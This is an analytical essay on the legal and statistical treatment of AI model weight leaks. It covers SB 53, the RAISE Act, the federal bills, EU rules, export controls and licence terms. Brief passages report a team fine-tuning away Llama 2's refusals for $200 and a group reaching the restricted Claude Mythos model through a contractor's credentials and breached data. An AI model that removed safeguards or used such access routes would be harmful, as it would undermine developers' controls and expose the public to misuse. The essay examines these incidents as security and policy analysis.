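Financial harm does not qualify unless it is enormous. The Act separately covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but only if it meets the scale and involves the kinds of conduct in the Act's definition of such a risk. A $200 million fraud carried out with a leaked model would meet neither condition.

The Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports from members of the public, so a recipient that discovers a leak from its own systems may report it. Only developers are required to report, because SB 53 places its duties on those who trained a frontier model, and neither the recipient nor the uploader did.

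### The computing threshold

These duties apply only to a "frontier model", which in California means a model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. None of the models in the three earlier cases comes close to that threshold. A common estimate of the operations used to train a language model is six times its number of weights times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training. Meta trained the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That comes to about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/180 of the threshold.

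The count includes the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

The result is less clear if a recipient performs the second stage. The finished model took the same total computing, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing to train a model. On the natural reading, this model makes neither company a frontier developer, because the original developer used 8 × 10^25 operations and the recipient used 3 × 10^25.

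The threshold matters more now that developers can build leading models with less computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. If his count covers every stage that the California rule covers, those models are not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic could then give a customer the weights of one without deploying a "frontier model", and someone could steal the weights without causing a "critical safety incident", even if the theft led to deaths.

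California has a procedure for correcting this. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The legislature would have to make any change. It would also have to weigh accuracy against simplicity, since SB 53 favours definitions that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. Developers can readily apply a count of operations before training, but a measure of ability would be hard to apply until the model exists.

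### New York's first and final definitions

New York's legislators began with a broader approach. The version they passed in June 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), listed "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights among its safety incidents. The incident didn't have to injure anyone, but it had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

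This list would have covered most of the ways a private copy can get out. A hacker who takes the files commits theft, and a recipient's employee who uploads them without permission misappropriates them. If a developer sends a customer a download link that works for anyone, and strangers find it, that is an inadvertent release. A deliberate handover is none of these, so the original RAISE Act, like the permission test, separated the handover from what might happen to the weights afterward.

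Its definition of "deploy" was stricter and included making a model "foreseeably available to one or more third parties". A developer that gave plain copies to thousands of lightly vetted applicants might have been responsible for making the model available to people who got it from those applicants, if it could have foreseen that they would pass it on. The legislators also prohibited deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Together, the two provisions could have made a careless handover unlawful in itself.

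The original text also held the developer responsible for harm caused by another person only if that person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of the developer's activities, those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced it. A separate provision made a recipient responsible as the "large developer" only if it acquired full intellectual property rights in the model and the seller kept none, so an ordinary customer with a licensed copy would not have qualified.

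Little of this survived in the final law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and replaces it with one modelled on California's SB 53. The new article drops the terms "inadvertent release" and "foreseeably". It defines "deploy" and "critical safety incident" as SB 53 does, including the injury condition for weights and the exception for development and evaluation.

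New York also adopted the 10^26 threshold with the same counting rule, and dropped a provision on distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs. The original Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. Under the final version, the smaller model must itself reach 10^26 operations, which makes it easier to hand over a small, capable model without any duty under the Act.

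New York remains stricter than California on timing. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. New York's penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original version. California's limit is $1 million per violation, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. The exemption changes little for a university that receives a copy of the weights from a company, since the duties would fall on the company anyway.

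According to Hochul's statement on signing the first version, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer's incident report may describe "limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge" when an unaffiliated third party has modified the model. This concession is sensible, because the developer can hardly investigate a fine-tuned copy on a stranger's computer. However, the authorities may therefore receive the least information about the copies that nobody controls.

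### The federal bills of 2026

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill proposed wider reporting duties by using California's definition of a weight incident without the injury condition. It would have treated any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, along with any unauthorised modification or exfiltration. Under the bill, the evaluator's upload in the California example would have been reportable as soon as strangers could download the files.

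The same text dropped the injury condition from another heading, "loss of control of such model", and left the phrase undefined. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. In context, "loss of control" almost certainly refers to a model that acts against its operators' wishes. Read literally, though, it could apply whenever a developer hands over a plain copy of the weights. Every open release would then be a reportable incident, which the sponsors can't have intended.

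FRONTIER also covered developers that first offer a model through an API and later share its weights. It listed "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A substantial modification would have required a new transparency report. It is uncertain whether a private handover counts as "releasing", and the bill would have given an official at the Department of Commerce 180 days to write criteria. The provision's purpose supports including at least some private copies, because someone who receives the weights can remove safeguards that an API user cannot.

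Another change in wording would have covered customers' copies more clearly. FRONTIER required large developers to describe how they protect "nonpublic" weights, while California and New York refer to "unreleased" ones. Weights on a bank's private servers are plainly nonpublic, whether or not they count as released.

The July bill was weaker on the threshold. It used the same 10^26 figure and let the Department of Commerce raise it but not lower it. The department could therefore exempt developers as computing became cheaper, but could not extend the bill to efficient models below the threshold, such as those Kaplan described.

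Other members of Congress proposed covering failed attempts as well. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill dated June, lists attempted theft of weights if the developer reasonably judges that it had a credible prospect of success, and evidence that someone has exfiltrated or "materially compromised" the weights. A developer that found its model on a file-sharing network would have such evidence, even without knowing which recipient was responsible.

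Trahan has since revised FRONTIER. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes her revision, as of 4 December, as one of three serious federal bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. The July version, by contrast, had a clause overriding state laws, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) named SB 53 and RAISE as its targets. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight* (Office of Rep. Obernolte) also promoted a uniform national standard. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

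Hashim and colleagues do not report whether the revision keeps the July definition of a weight incident, so this comparison uses the July text. They report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The Act's effect on private copies would depend heavily on whether giving the weights to one customer counts as a release.

| | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE, original | RAISE, final (from January 2027) | FRONTIER, July 2026 text |
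|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a customer the weights | Deployment | Deployment | Deployment | Deployment, and possibly a substantial modification |
| Giving an evaluator the weights | Not deployment | Not deployment | Not deployment | Not deployment |
| Recipient publishes the weights, nobody hurt | No report | Report if it shows increased risk of critical harm | No report | Report |
| Time to report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Not compared here |
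| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |

### The EU: placing a model on the market

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, imposes duties on a provider when it first places a general-purpose model on the EU market. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission gave examples of how this can happen, including through an API, a public download, a physical copy or a copy on the customer's own infrastructure. Giving a customer a private copy can therefore count as placing the model on the market, just as a public release can.

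Suppose an American developer installs a new model on the servers of a German insurer, its first customer in the EU. The developer has placed the model on the market and, as its provider, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Receiving the model does not make the insurer its provider, although the insurer may take on other duties for an AI system it builds around the model. If the developer had already sold API access to the model in the EU, the insurer's copy is not the first supply, and the developer already had these duties.

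The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A copy given to an evaluator before launch would normally fall within this exclusion, much as it falls outside California's definition of "deploy".

A recipient who modifies the model can become a provider too. The indicative threshold in the guidelines is a modification that uses one-third of the computing that went into the original model. Removing a model's refusals for $200, as Lermen's team did with Llama 2, would fall far below that. Under the guidelines, the Commission also regards a company as the model's provider if it builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU even though the developer clearly excluded the EU from the territory where others may distribute or use the model.

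These rules fit an unauthorised upload poorly. A provider is someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. An employee who uploads an employer's copy has done neither. The Act's category for distributors covers people who supply AI systems, not models. The developer did not choose to supply the model this way. If it had already sold the model in the EU, it remains the provider. Otherwise, it has a good argument that a stranger's upload cannot place its model on the market, although the guidelines do not settle the point and do not bind the courts.

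### Unauthorised releases in the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to ensure adequate cybersecurity. It presumes that models above 10^25 operations have this status. The recital explaining the duty distinguishes accidental leakage, unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft. SB 53 mentions neither leakage nor unauthorised releases. The EU threshold is also ten times lower, so some Claude models that fall outside SB 53 may well exceed it.

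The Commission's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet the duty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral signed it, and Meta refused. Its security commitment requires signatories to protect their models throughout the models' lives so that the risks from "unauthorised releases", unauthorised access and theft remain acceptable. If a developer approves a handover and the recipient then uploads the weights, only the upload is an unauthorised release. The commitment covers the risk from such a release even outside the developer's own premises, so a signatory that gives out plain copies has to consider what its recipients might do.

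The commitment does not cover a model if the public can download the weights of a more capable one. It also ends once the protected model's own weights are "publicly available for download" or the developer has securely deleted them. Both limits use the public availability test, and neither has a condition about permission.

Taken literally, the commitment ends with an unauthorised upload, because the weights are then available to the public no matter who uploaded them. A practical argument also supports this reading, since guarding the developer's own copy no longer keeps the model from anyone who wants it.

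The argument against is that a developer could escape a duty by failing to meet it. Signatories promise to guard against unauthorised releases, and it would be odd if the first such release cancelled the promise. The developer may also still have something worth protecting, because weights described as "available" can be incomplete or available only briefly. Miqu came out as a quantised file, and the full-precision weights stayed private. The last person sharing a torrent can stop, or a site can delete the only upload within an hour.

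The better reading is that the commitment ends only for the particular weights that the public can obtain, and only once it can obtain them. The commitment would still apply to a more precise version, and the Commission could still examine whether the developer's earlier protection was adequate. The Code also has signatories report serious cybersecurity breaches, including exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning of them, even if no injury has occurred.

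The exemption for weaker models creates a larger problem. Read literally, it would let every signatory stop applying the security commitment to all its less capable models if a recipient published one of the world's most capable models. The argument for the exemption is that a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one anybody can download. This also holds when the better model is an unauthorised copy, although law-abiding companies will not use a leaked model and a hosting site may remove it. If the exemption applied only when the better model was released with authorisation, one careless recipient could not reduce every signatory's duties.

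The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems but would not change who counts as the provider of a model.

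### US export controls

Export law regulates the transfer itself. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, sending controlled technology abroad is an export even if the recipient keeps it secret, and disclosing it to a foreign national inside the United States can count as one too. An American developer that gives weights to a trusted partner in another country may therefore need a licence, even though the transfer is not a leak under the permission test.

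In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applied this approach to weights directly. Its AI diffusion rule created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporters would have needed a licence for most destinations, with an exception for companies based in certain allied countries. The Bureau exempted published weights, since licensing does little to control a file that anyone can download. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open ones, for much the same reason as the drafters of the EU Code.

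The control was never put into practice. Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Because weights have no category of their own, most unpublished weights fall under the general provisions of the Regulations, in the residual class of goods and technology that exporters can usually send without a licence. Exporters still need a licence for embargoed countries, for people and companies on the government's restricted lists, and for certain uses connected with weapons or military intelligence. A developer giving a copy to a foreign bank therefore has to check who the bank is and what it will do with the model.

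The Regulations do not cover published technology, but technology counts as "published" only if the public can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". An open release meets that condition if its licence lets everyone redistribute the weights. LLaMA's gated release did not, because Meta restricted who could have the files. An unauthorised torrent is harder to classify, because anyone can download it but the developer's restrictions formally remain. An American company would be taking a legal risk if it relied on the torrent to treat the weights as published, particularly if it was the developer that had imposed those restrictions.

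## Which access arrangements make onward publication foreseeable

A developer can estimate how likely it is that one of the recipients will publish its weights, though it usually cannot predict which one. The estimate depends on how many people can copy the files and how likely each is to publish them. In the ordinary sense, publication is foreseeable if a sensible developer would have expected it, or at least planned for it, before sharing the weights. Courts apply a narrower test when they decide liability.

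### How small risks add up

Suppose each recipient has the same chance, p, of publishing the weights in a given year, and no recipient's behaviour affects another's. The chance that one recipient does not publish is 1 − p. The chance that none of n recipients publishes is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, the chance of publication is about 1% with ten recipients, 63% with a thousand, and 99% with five thousand. Extra years have the same effect as extra recipients. Ten recipients who keep their copies for ten years add up to 100 recipient-years, which gives a 9.5% chance of publication over that time.

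Recipients differ in how careful they are. If recipient i has its own chance p_i, the formula becomes 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), where ∏ means multiply the terms for all the recipients. If 99 recipients have a chance of 0.01% each and one careless recipient has a chance of 5%, the combined chance is 5.9%. Dropping 50 of the careful recipients lowers it only to 5.5%, but dropping the careless one lowers it to 1%. When the chances are small, the combined chance is close to their sum, so the largest ones contribute the most.

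The chance of publication also depends on how many people at each firm can read the files, because usually one employee acting alone uploads them. If 40 firms have access, 100 people at each can read the files, and each person has a 0.01% chance of publishing them in a year, the chance that at least one of the 4,000 people does so is 33%. A developer that applied the 0.01% to each firm instead would estimate 0.4%. If every firm restricted the files to five people, the chance would fall from 33% to 2%.

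All these values of p are assumptions, because nobody appears to have measured the rate for model weights. The formula also treats recipients as independent, which is not fully true. Several may use the same contractor, for example. If ten recipients each have a 0.1% chance of publication and all of that risk comes from one shared contractor, the chance for the whole group is 0.1% instead of 1%, because either all the copies get out or none do. In practice, though, a shared contractor often adds a risk that the recipients would not otherwise have had, which raises p for all of them.

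The model's popularity also raises or lowers p for all recipients at once. A developer might think p is equally likely to be 0.01%, if the model attracts little interest, or 0.19%, if it attracts a lot. The average is still 0.1%, but with a thousand recipients the chance of publication is 9.5% in the first case and 85% in the second. Those chances average 47%, below the 63% that the simple formula gives.

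### Estimates from exposed secrets

The nearest published estimates come from research on conspiracies. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) asked how long a large group could keep a secret, to test claims such as a faked moon landing. He used the same expression, 1 − (1 − p)^N, to calculate the yearly chance that at least one of N people talks, and treated the result as a constant rate of exposure. He estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

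| Secret | People | Years until exposure | Estimated yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00041% |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from African-American men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00042% |
| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

The highest estimate is 60 times the lowest. Applied to the 4,000 people at forty firms, the lowest gives a 1.6% chance of publication within a year and the highest gives 62%. The assumed 0.01% falls within the range of estimates, but that range is too wide to support any particular figure.

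Grimes deliberately used headcounts that were too high, which makes his estimates of p too low. His figure of 30,000 people for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the real number could have been hundreds or even tens. If 300 people knew, the estimate of p for PRISM rises a hundredfold, to 0.041%.

Selection bias, however, may have made Grimes's estimates too high. Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes used only secrets that came out, and that nobody can count the ones that did not. Grimes accepts this possibility but thinks the generous headcounts more than make up for it. Three cases are too few to settle the question, and Hagen considers them too different to combine. For instance, the Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, while Edward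 Snowden took extraordinary risks to reveal the NSA's surveillance.

Hagen also discusses an objection by another critic, Dentith, that none of the three whistle-blowers had taken part in the conspiracy they exposed. Hagen replies that they still worked inside the institutions concerned. For model weights, a developer needs to count the people who work inside the institutions, because an engineer who can open the files can upload them whether or not anyone consulted him about the contract.

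Grimes's original formula worked for a group of constant size, but if members died or left, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out could fall over time, which is impossible. A reader and Grimes discussed the problem in *Reader Comments* (nmrqip and drg85, 2016) within three days of publication. In March, Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk as the group changes. His conclusions did not change, because they assumed a constant group size. His *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* also uses the corrected formula and still treats each disclosure as independent.

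Developers need to add up the risk in the same way, because their lists of recipients tend to grow. If a developer has ten recipients in the first year, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third, that makes 1,110 recipient-years. If each recipient-year carries a 0.1% chance of publication, the chance that the weights are published by the end of the third year is 67%.

Weights also differ from the secrets Grimes studied in that they can't slip out in conversation. Someone has to copy large files or leave them exposed, which should make accidents rarer. But a whistle-blower has to convince people, and Hagen gives examples of confessions that changed few minds, whereas anyone can check an uploaded model by running it. The motive for leaking weights can also be much weaker. Snowden gave up his normal life for a cause, while Mensch described the employee who uploaded Miqu as merely over-enthusiastic.

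### Handovers that stayed private

Selection bias also distorts what is known about model weights. LLaMA and Miqu became famous because their files became public, whereas journalists have nothing to report when a recipient keeps its copy private.

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released four sizes over nine months while sharing the model with four research partners. Cornell University studied whether machine-written disinformation fooled people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might misuse the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias,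 and the University of Texas at Austin tested ways of detecting the model's text.

OpenAI gave each partner the model, a secure interface for generating text with it, or both, so at most four partners held copies. It negotiated the terms at length with each one. According to OpenAI's published summary, a partner could use the model only for approved research and could not give it to anyone else. The partner had to report on its work every four weeks and submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI strictly limited its own liability but left the partner's unlimited. No partner is known to have published the model before OpenAI released the full version in November 2019.

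That result is encouraging but weak evidence of a low p. Four partners over nine months amount to three recipient-years at most. Even if each partner had a 10% chance of publishing in a year, there was a 73% chance that none would. The partners also had less to gain from publishing than someone with the only copy of a celebrated model, because OpenAI had already released smaller versions and a group at Brown University had published a similar model.

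Solaiman and colleagues describe a trade-off in expanding the programme, since adding partners makes premature release more likely, including through hacks. They also suggest vetting researchers once and letting them use several models on the same terms. This would save a lot of negotiation, but a mistake in vetting one person could expose every model that person received.

Cloud hosts have a longer record. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that OpenAI said in October 2023 that it did not distribute its proprietary weights outside the company except to Microsoft, its technology partner. No cloud host is known to have published a closed model that it ran for a developer. But a host that lost a developer's files would risk a large business, and it employs security staff to prevent that. A university laboratory might have no such business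 to lose and no such staff, so the hosts' record is a poor guide to how safe the same files would be there.

Some attempts to delay publication have failed. In 2022 Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Developers use the time between release stages to watch for misuse and study possible harms, so the leak left Stability less time for these precautions, even though it had always planned to publish.

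We can roughly estimate p from the first LLaMA release. If all 4,000 researchers had their copies from the first day, the week before the torrent appeared comes to about 77 recipient-years. One publication in that time implies a rate of 1.3% per recipient per year, or more if Meta had approved fewer people by then. This is almost certainly too high for recipients in general, because it comes from one notorious case. Still, if p had been 0.1%, the chance of publication in that first week would have been only 7%, so either Meta was unlucky or its recipients were riskier than that.

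### Access beyond the chosen firms

Access can also spread to people whom neither the developer nor its customers chose. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Selected organisations could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and about 40 other organisations.

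Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got access to Claude Mythos on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group worked out where to find the model by combining that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, a recruiting and training start-up. The group was still using the model two weeks later.

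Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond it. Nobody reported that the group had taken any weights. The group could send requests to Mythos but had no copy of the model to publish.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that unauthorised access like that to Anthropic's Mythos model "was bound to happen", because thousands of people across the chosen companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*). The calculation for forty firms uses the same reasoning. Yet the group apparently got in through a contractor working for Anthropic, whom a count of the chosen companies' staff would have missed. A developer estimating its risk has to include the staff of its own contractors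 and of its recipients' contractors.

In June Anthropic expanded access to Mythos to more than 150 organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. If each organisation has 100 users, and each user has a 0.01% chance of sharing access in a year, the chance that at least one user does so rises from 39% with 50 organisations to 78% with 150.

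Anthropic could accept more of this risk because it could withdraw access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every customer after the US government ordered it in June to keep them from all foreign nationals. It had earlier revoked a South Korean telecommunications company's access to Mythos after American officials became concerned, according to an account published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. If these customers had held plain copies of the weights, Anthropic could only have asked them to stop using the files.

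### What raises or lowers the risk

No study compares the features of a handover that affect p, so any ranking is a judgement based on a few cases and the arithmetic. A seal on the weights probably matters most, because someone who cannot read the files cannot publish them in usable form. This protection depends on the strength of the seal, and it is lost if someone obtains both the files and the keys.

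How foreseeable onward publication is also depends on how many people can read the files. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, describes dozens of methods that attackers could use. It advises developers to reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights, set up programmes against insider threats, and have outsiders simulate attacks. RAND has since extended this work to the ideas behind a model, such as training methods. It notes that these ideas can be disclosed in a conversation or a few lines of code, whereas a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* therefore recommends compartmentalisation, which includes limiting where the complete information is kept and who can reach it.

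Giving out plain copies increases the number of people who can read the weights. Suppose 50 of a developer's staff can read them. If the developer gives copies to ten firms with 100 readers each, the total rises to 1,050 readers, and the developer probably doesn't know most of their names. A contract that limits each firm to five named readers would keep the total at 100, if the firms comply.

Vetting is also valuable, because the least careful recipients account for much of the risk. It works best when the developer is willing to refuse someone. But developers usually vet the firm, not every employee, and an employee who later uploads the files may have joined after the developer approved the firm.

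Public interest in a model can raise p for everyone who holds it. 4chan users eagerly downloaded both LLaMA and Miqu. The group that gained access to Mythos belonged to a private forum that gathers information about unreleased models. Tim Mackey of Black Duck Software told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing had in effect challenged people to get in. A developer that promotes a model as too dangerous to release should expect more attempts to gain access to it.

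Traceability and penalties probably matter less than contracts imply. They deter only people who know that the developer can identify them and who expect it to act. Miqu's watermark did not deter the employee who uploaded the model, who may not have known it was watermarked. Penalties also fall mainly on the recipient, as in OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners. This gives a firm reason to supervise its staff, but an employee may never have read the contract.

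File size is the weakest protection. A very large file may discourage casual downloaders, but it will not stop a determined uploader, who can send even a large model in minutes over a fast connection.

### What a developer should expect

These considerations support different expectations for each access arrangement.

| Arrangement | What a reasonable developer would expect |
|---|---|
| API | Customers hold no weights to publish, but some will share accounts or lose their credentials |
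| Hosting by a cloud partner | Publication is unlikely if few of the host's staff can read the files |
| Sealed deployment | Publication is unlikely unless someone breaks the seal or obtains the keys |
| Plain copies for a few recipients | Publication is unlikely in any one year, but likely enough over several years to need a plan |
| Gated release to thousands | Someone will probably publish the weights within a year, and perhaps within weeks |
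| Open release | The developer publishes the weights itself |

Plain copies for a few recipients are the hardest case to judge, because the risk depends heavily on details such as how many people can read the weights. Suppose ten firms have 100 readers each, and every reader has a 0.01% chance of publishing in a year. The chance of publication is 9.5% in the first year and 39% over five years. With five readers at each firm, it is 0.5% in the first year and 2.5% over five. The developer should prepare for publication in the first case, even though it will probably not happen, but could reasonably be surprised by it in the second.

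To keep the yearly chance of publication below 5% in a gated release to 4,000 people, p would have to be below about 0.0013%, or roughly one publication per 78,000 recipient-years. That might be realistic if every recipient were as careful as a major cloud host, but it is hard to believe of people whom the developer knows mainly from their application forms.

Mistral's relaxed response to Miqu suggests that a developer may not need its weights to stay private forever. If it expects better open models to appear within a year, it can reasonably hand over plain copies, which it would not do if the weights had to stay private for five years. It should be more cautious if the model has dangerous abilities, because a published copy keeps those abilities after better models have replaced it.

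## What licences and contracts can bind, and whom

A developer's legal position weakens as a copy of its weights passes from one person to the next. In the insurance example, the insurer's engineer gives the files to a friend, who uploads them, and a stranger then obtains them. Only the insurer signed the developer's contract. To sue the friend or the stranger, the developer needs either licence terms that bind anyone who uses the files or a right under trade-secret or copyright law, which doesn't depend on agreement.

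### What the insurer can promise

A handover contract can contain two similar promises. The insurer may agree to keep the weights secret, under a confidentiality clause, and not to pass copies on, under a ban on redistribution. Confidentiality clauses usually stop applying to information that becomes public through no fault of the recipient. If another customer publishes the weights, the insurer may therefore be free to discuss them, but the ban would still prevent it from offering its own copy for download.

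Limits on staff access make a breach easier to prove. If the contract names five readers and the insurer lets a hundred engineers open the files, the insurer has breached the contract even if the files never leak. The developer can also ask each named reader to sign a personal undertaking. An engineer could rarely pay for the loss of a valuable model, but someone who has signed has at least seen the rules. A right of audit lets the developer inspect logs and servers for forbidden copies, although no inspection can rule out a copy on someone's drive at home.

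Damages are harder to arrange because a court would normally try to put the developer where it would have been had the insurer kept its promise, which means estimating what the model would have earned if it had stayed private. The parties can agree a sum in advance, and American courts generally enforce it if it was a reasonable forecast and not a punishment. Commercial contracts often cap liability instead. If the cap is one year's fees of $2 million and the developer loses $100 million, it recovers 2% of its loss. OpenAI left its GPT-2 partners' liability unlimited, but a university or start-up that accepts such a term may be unable to pay. A court can also order the insurer to delete its copy, but this doesn't remove the copies that strangers hold.

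In the United States, federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, describe a split among the courts over contracts that forbid copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one federal appeals court held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright and may be enforced. Another ruled against the lyrics site Genius in 2022, after Genius sued Google for copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its terms of service could not give it control over copying that copyright law did not.

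In 2024 a California judge, William Alsup, rejected similar claims by the social media company X against Bright Data, which had collected and sold public posts. He distinguished terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users from an arm's-length contract between two sophisticated parties. A negotiated handover of weights is an arm's-length contract, so it should survive even if other courts follow him. A confidentiality clause is safer still, because the court that later ruled against Genius had held in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) that a breach of confidence makes a trade-secret claim different in kind from a claim about copying. Developers therefore have good reason to build their contracts around secrecy.

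### Four sets of terms on redistribution

Developers that cannot negotiate with every recipient use standard licences, which differ widely in what a holder may pass on.

| | LLaMA research licence (2023) | Llama 4 licence (2025) | CreativeML Open RAIL-M | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the weights on | Only for the holder's own non-commercial research | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
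| What must go with them | The licence and an attribution notice | The licence and an attribution notice, with "Built with Llama" on a related page or product | The licence, existing notices and the restrictions on use | The licence and existing notices |
| Limits on use | No commercial, military or surveillance use, among others | Meta's acceptable use policy; very large companies need separate permission | A list of prohibited uses | None |
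| How permission ends | Automatically on breach, or whenever Meta gives notice | Meta may end it for breach, and the holder must then delete the files | Irrevocable, but the developer may restrict uses that break the terms | Irrevocable for those who meet the conditions |

Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* was looser than the model's reputation suggests. It let researchers "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for non-commercial research, and did not require them to keep the weights secret. The upload to 4chan almost certainly broke the terms, because posting a model for anonymous strangers is hard to describe as the poster's own research. But a researcher who sent the files to a co-author at another university, with the licence attached, could argue that Meta had allowed it. So some onward distribution of LLaMA may not have been a leak, even under the permission test.

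The agreement had other gaps. It covered programs, algorithms, code and software without naming weights, and it did not require holders to delete their copies when the licence ended. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) names "trained model weights" and requires deletion.

The Llama 4 agreement also has a flow-down clause, which requires anyone who distributes the model, or a product that contains it, to supply a copy of the agreement. The sender does not have to collect a signature, because "using or distributing any portion" of the materials counts as acceptance. Meta therefore depends on the text reaching the next holder. American courts usually bind people to online terms if they had reasonable notice of them, but Henderson and Lemley point out that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. Someone who finds the files without the licence has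 not had that notice.

Responsible AI licences (RAIL) permit redistribution but forbid certain uses. Under CreativeML Open RAIL-M, the licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5, anyone who passes the model on must include those restrictions as an enforceable term in any agreement that governs the recipient's use. In principle this creates a chain of contracts, each between one holder and the next, and the developer is a party only to the first. To enforce a later contract, the developer would have to show that the parties meant to give it that right, or rely on copyright instead.

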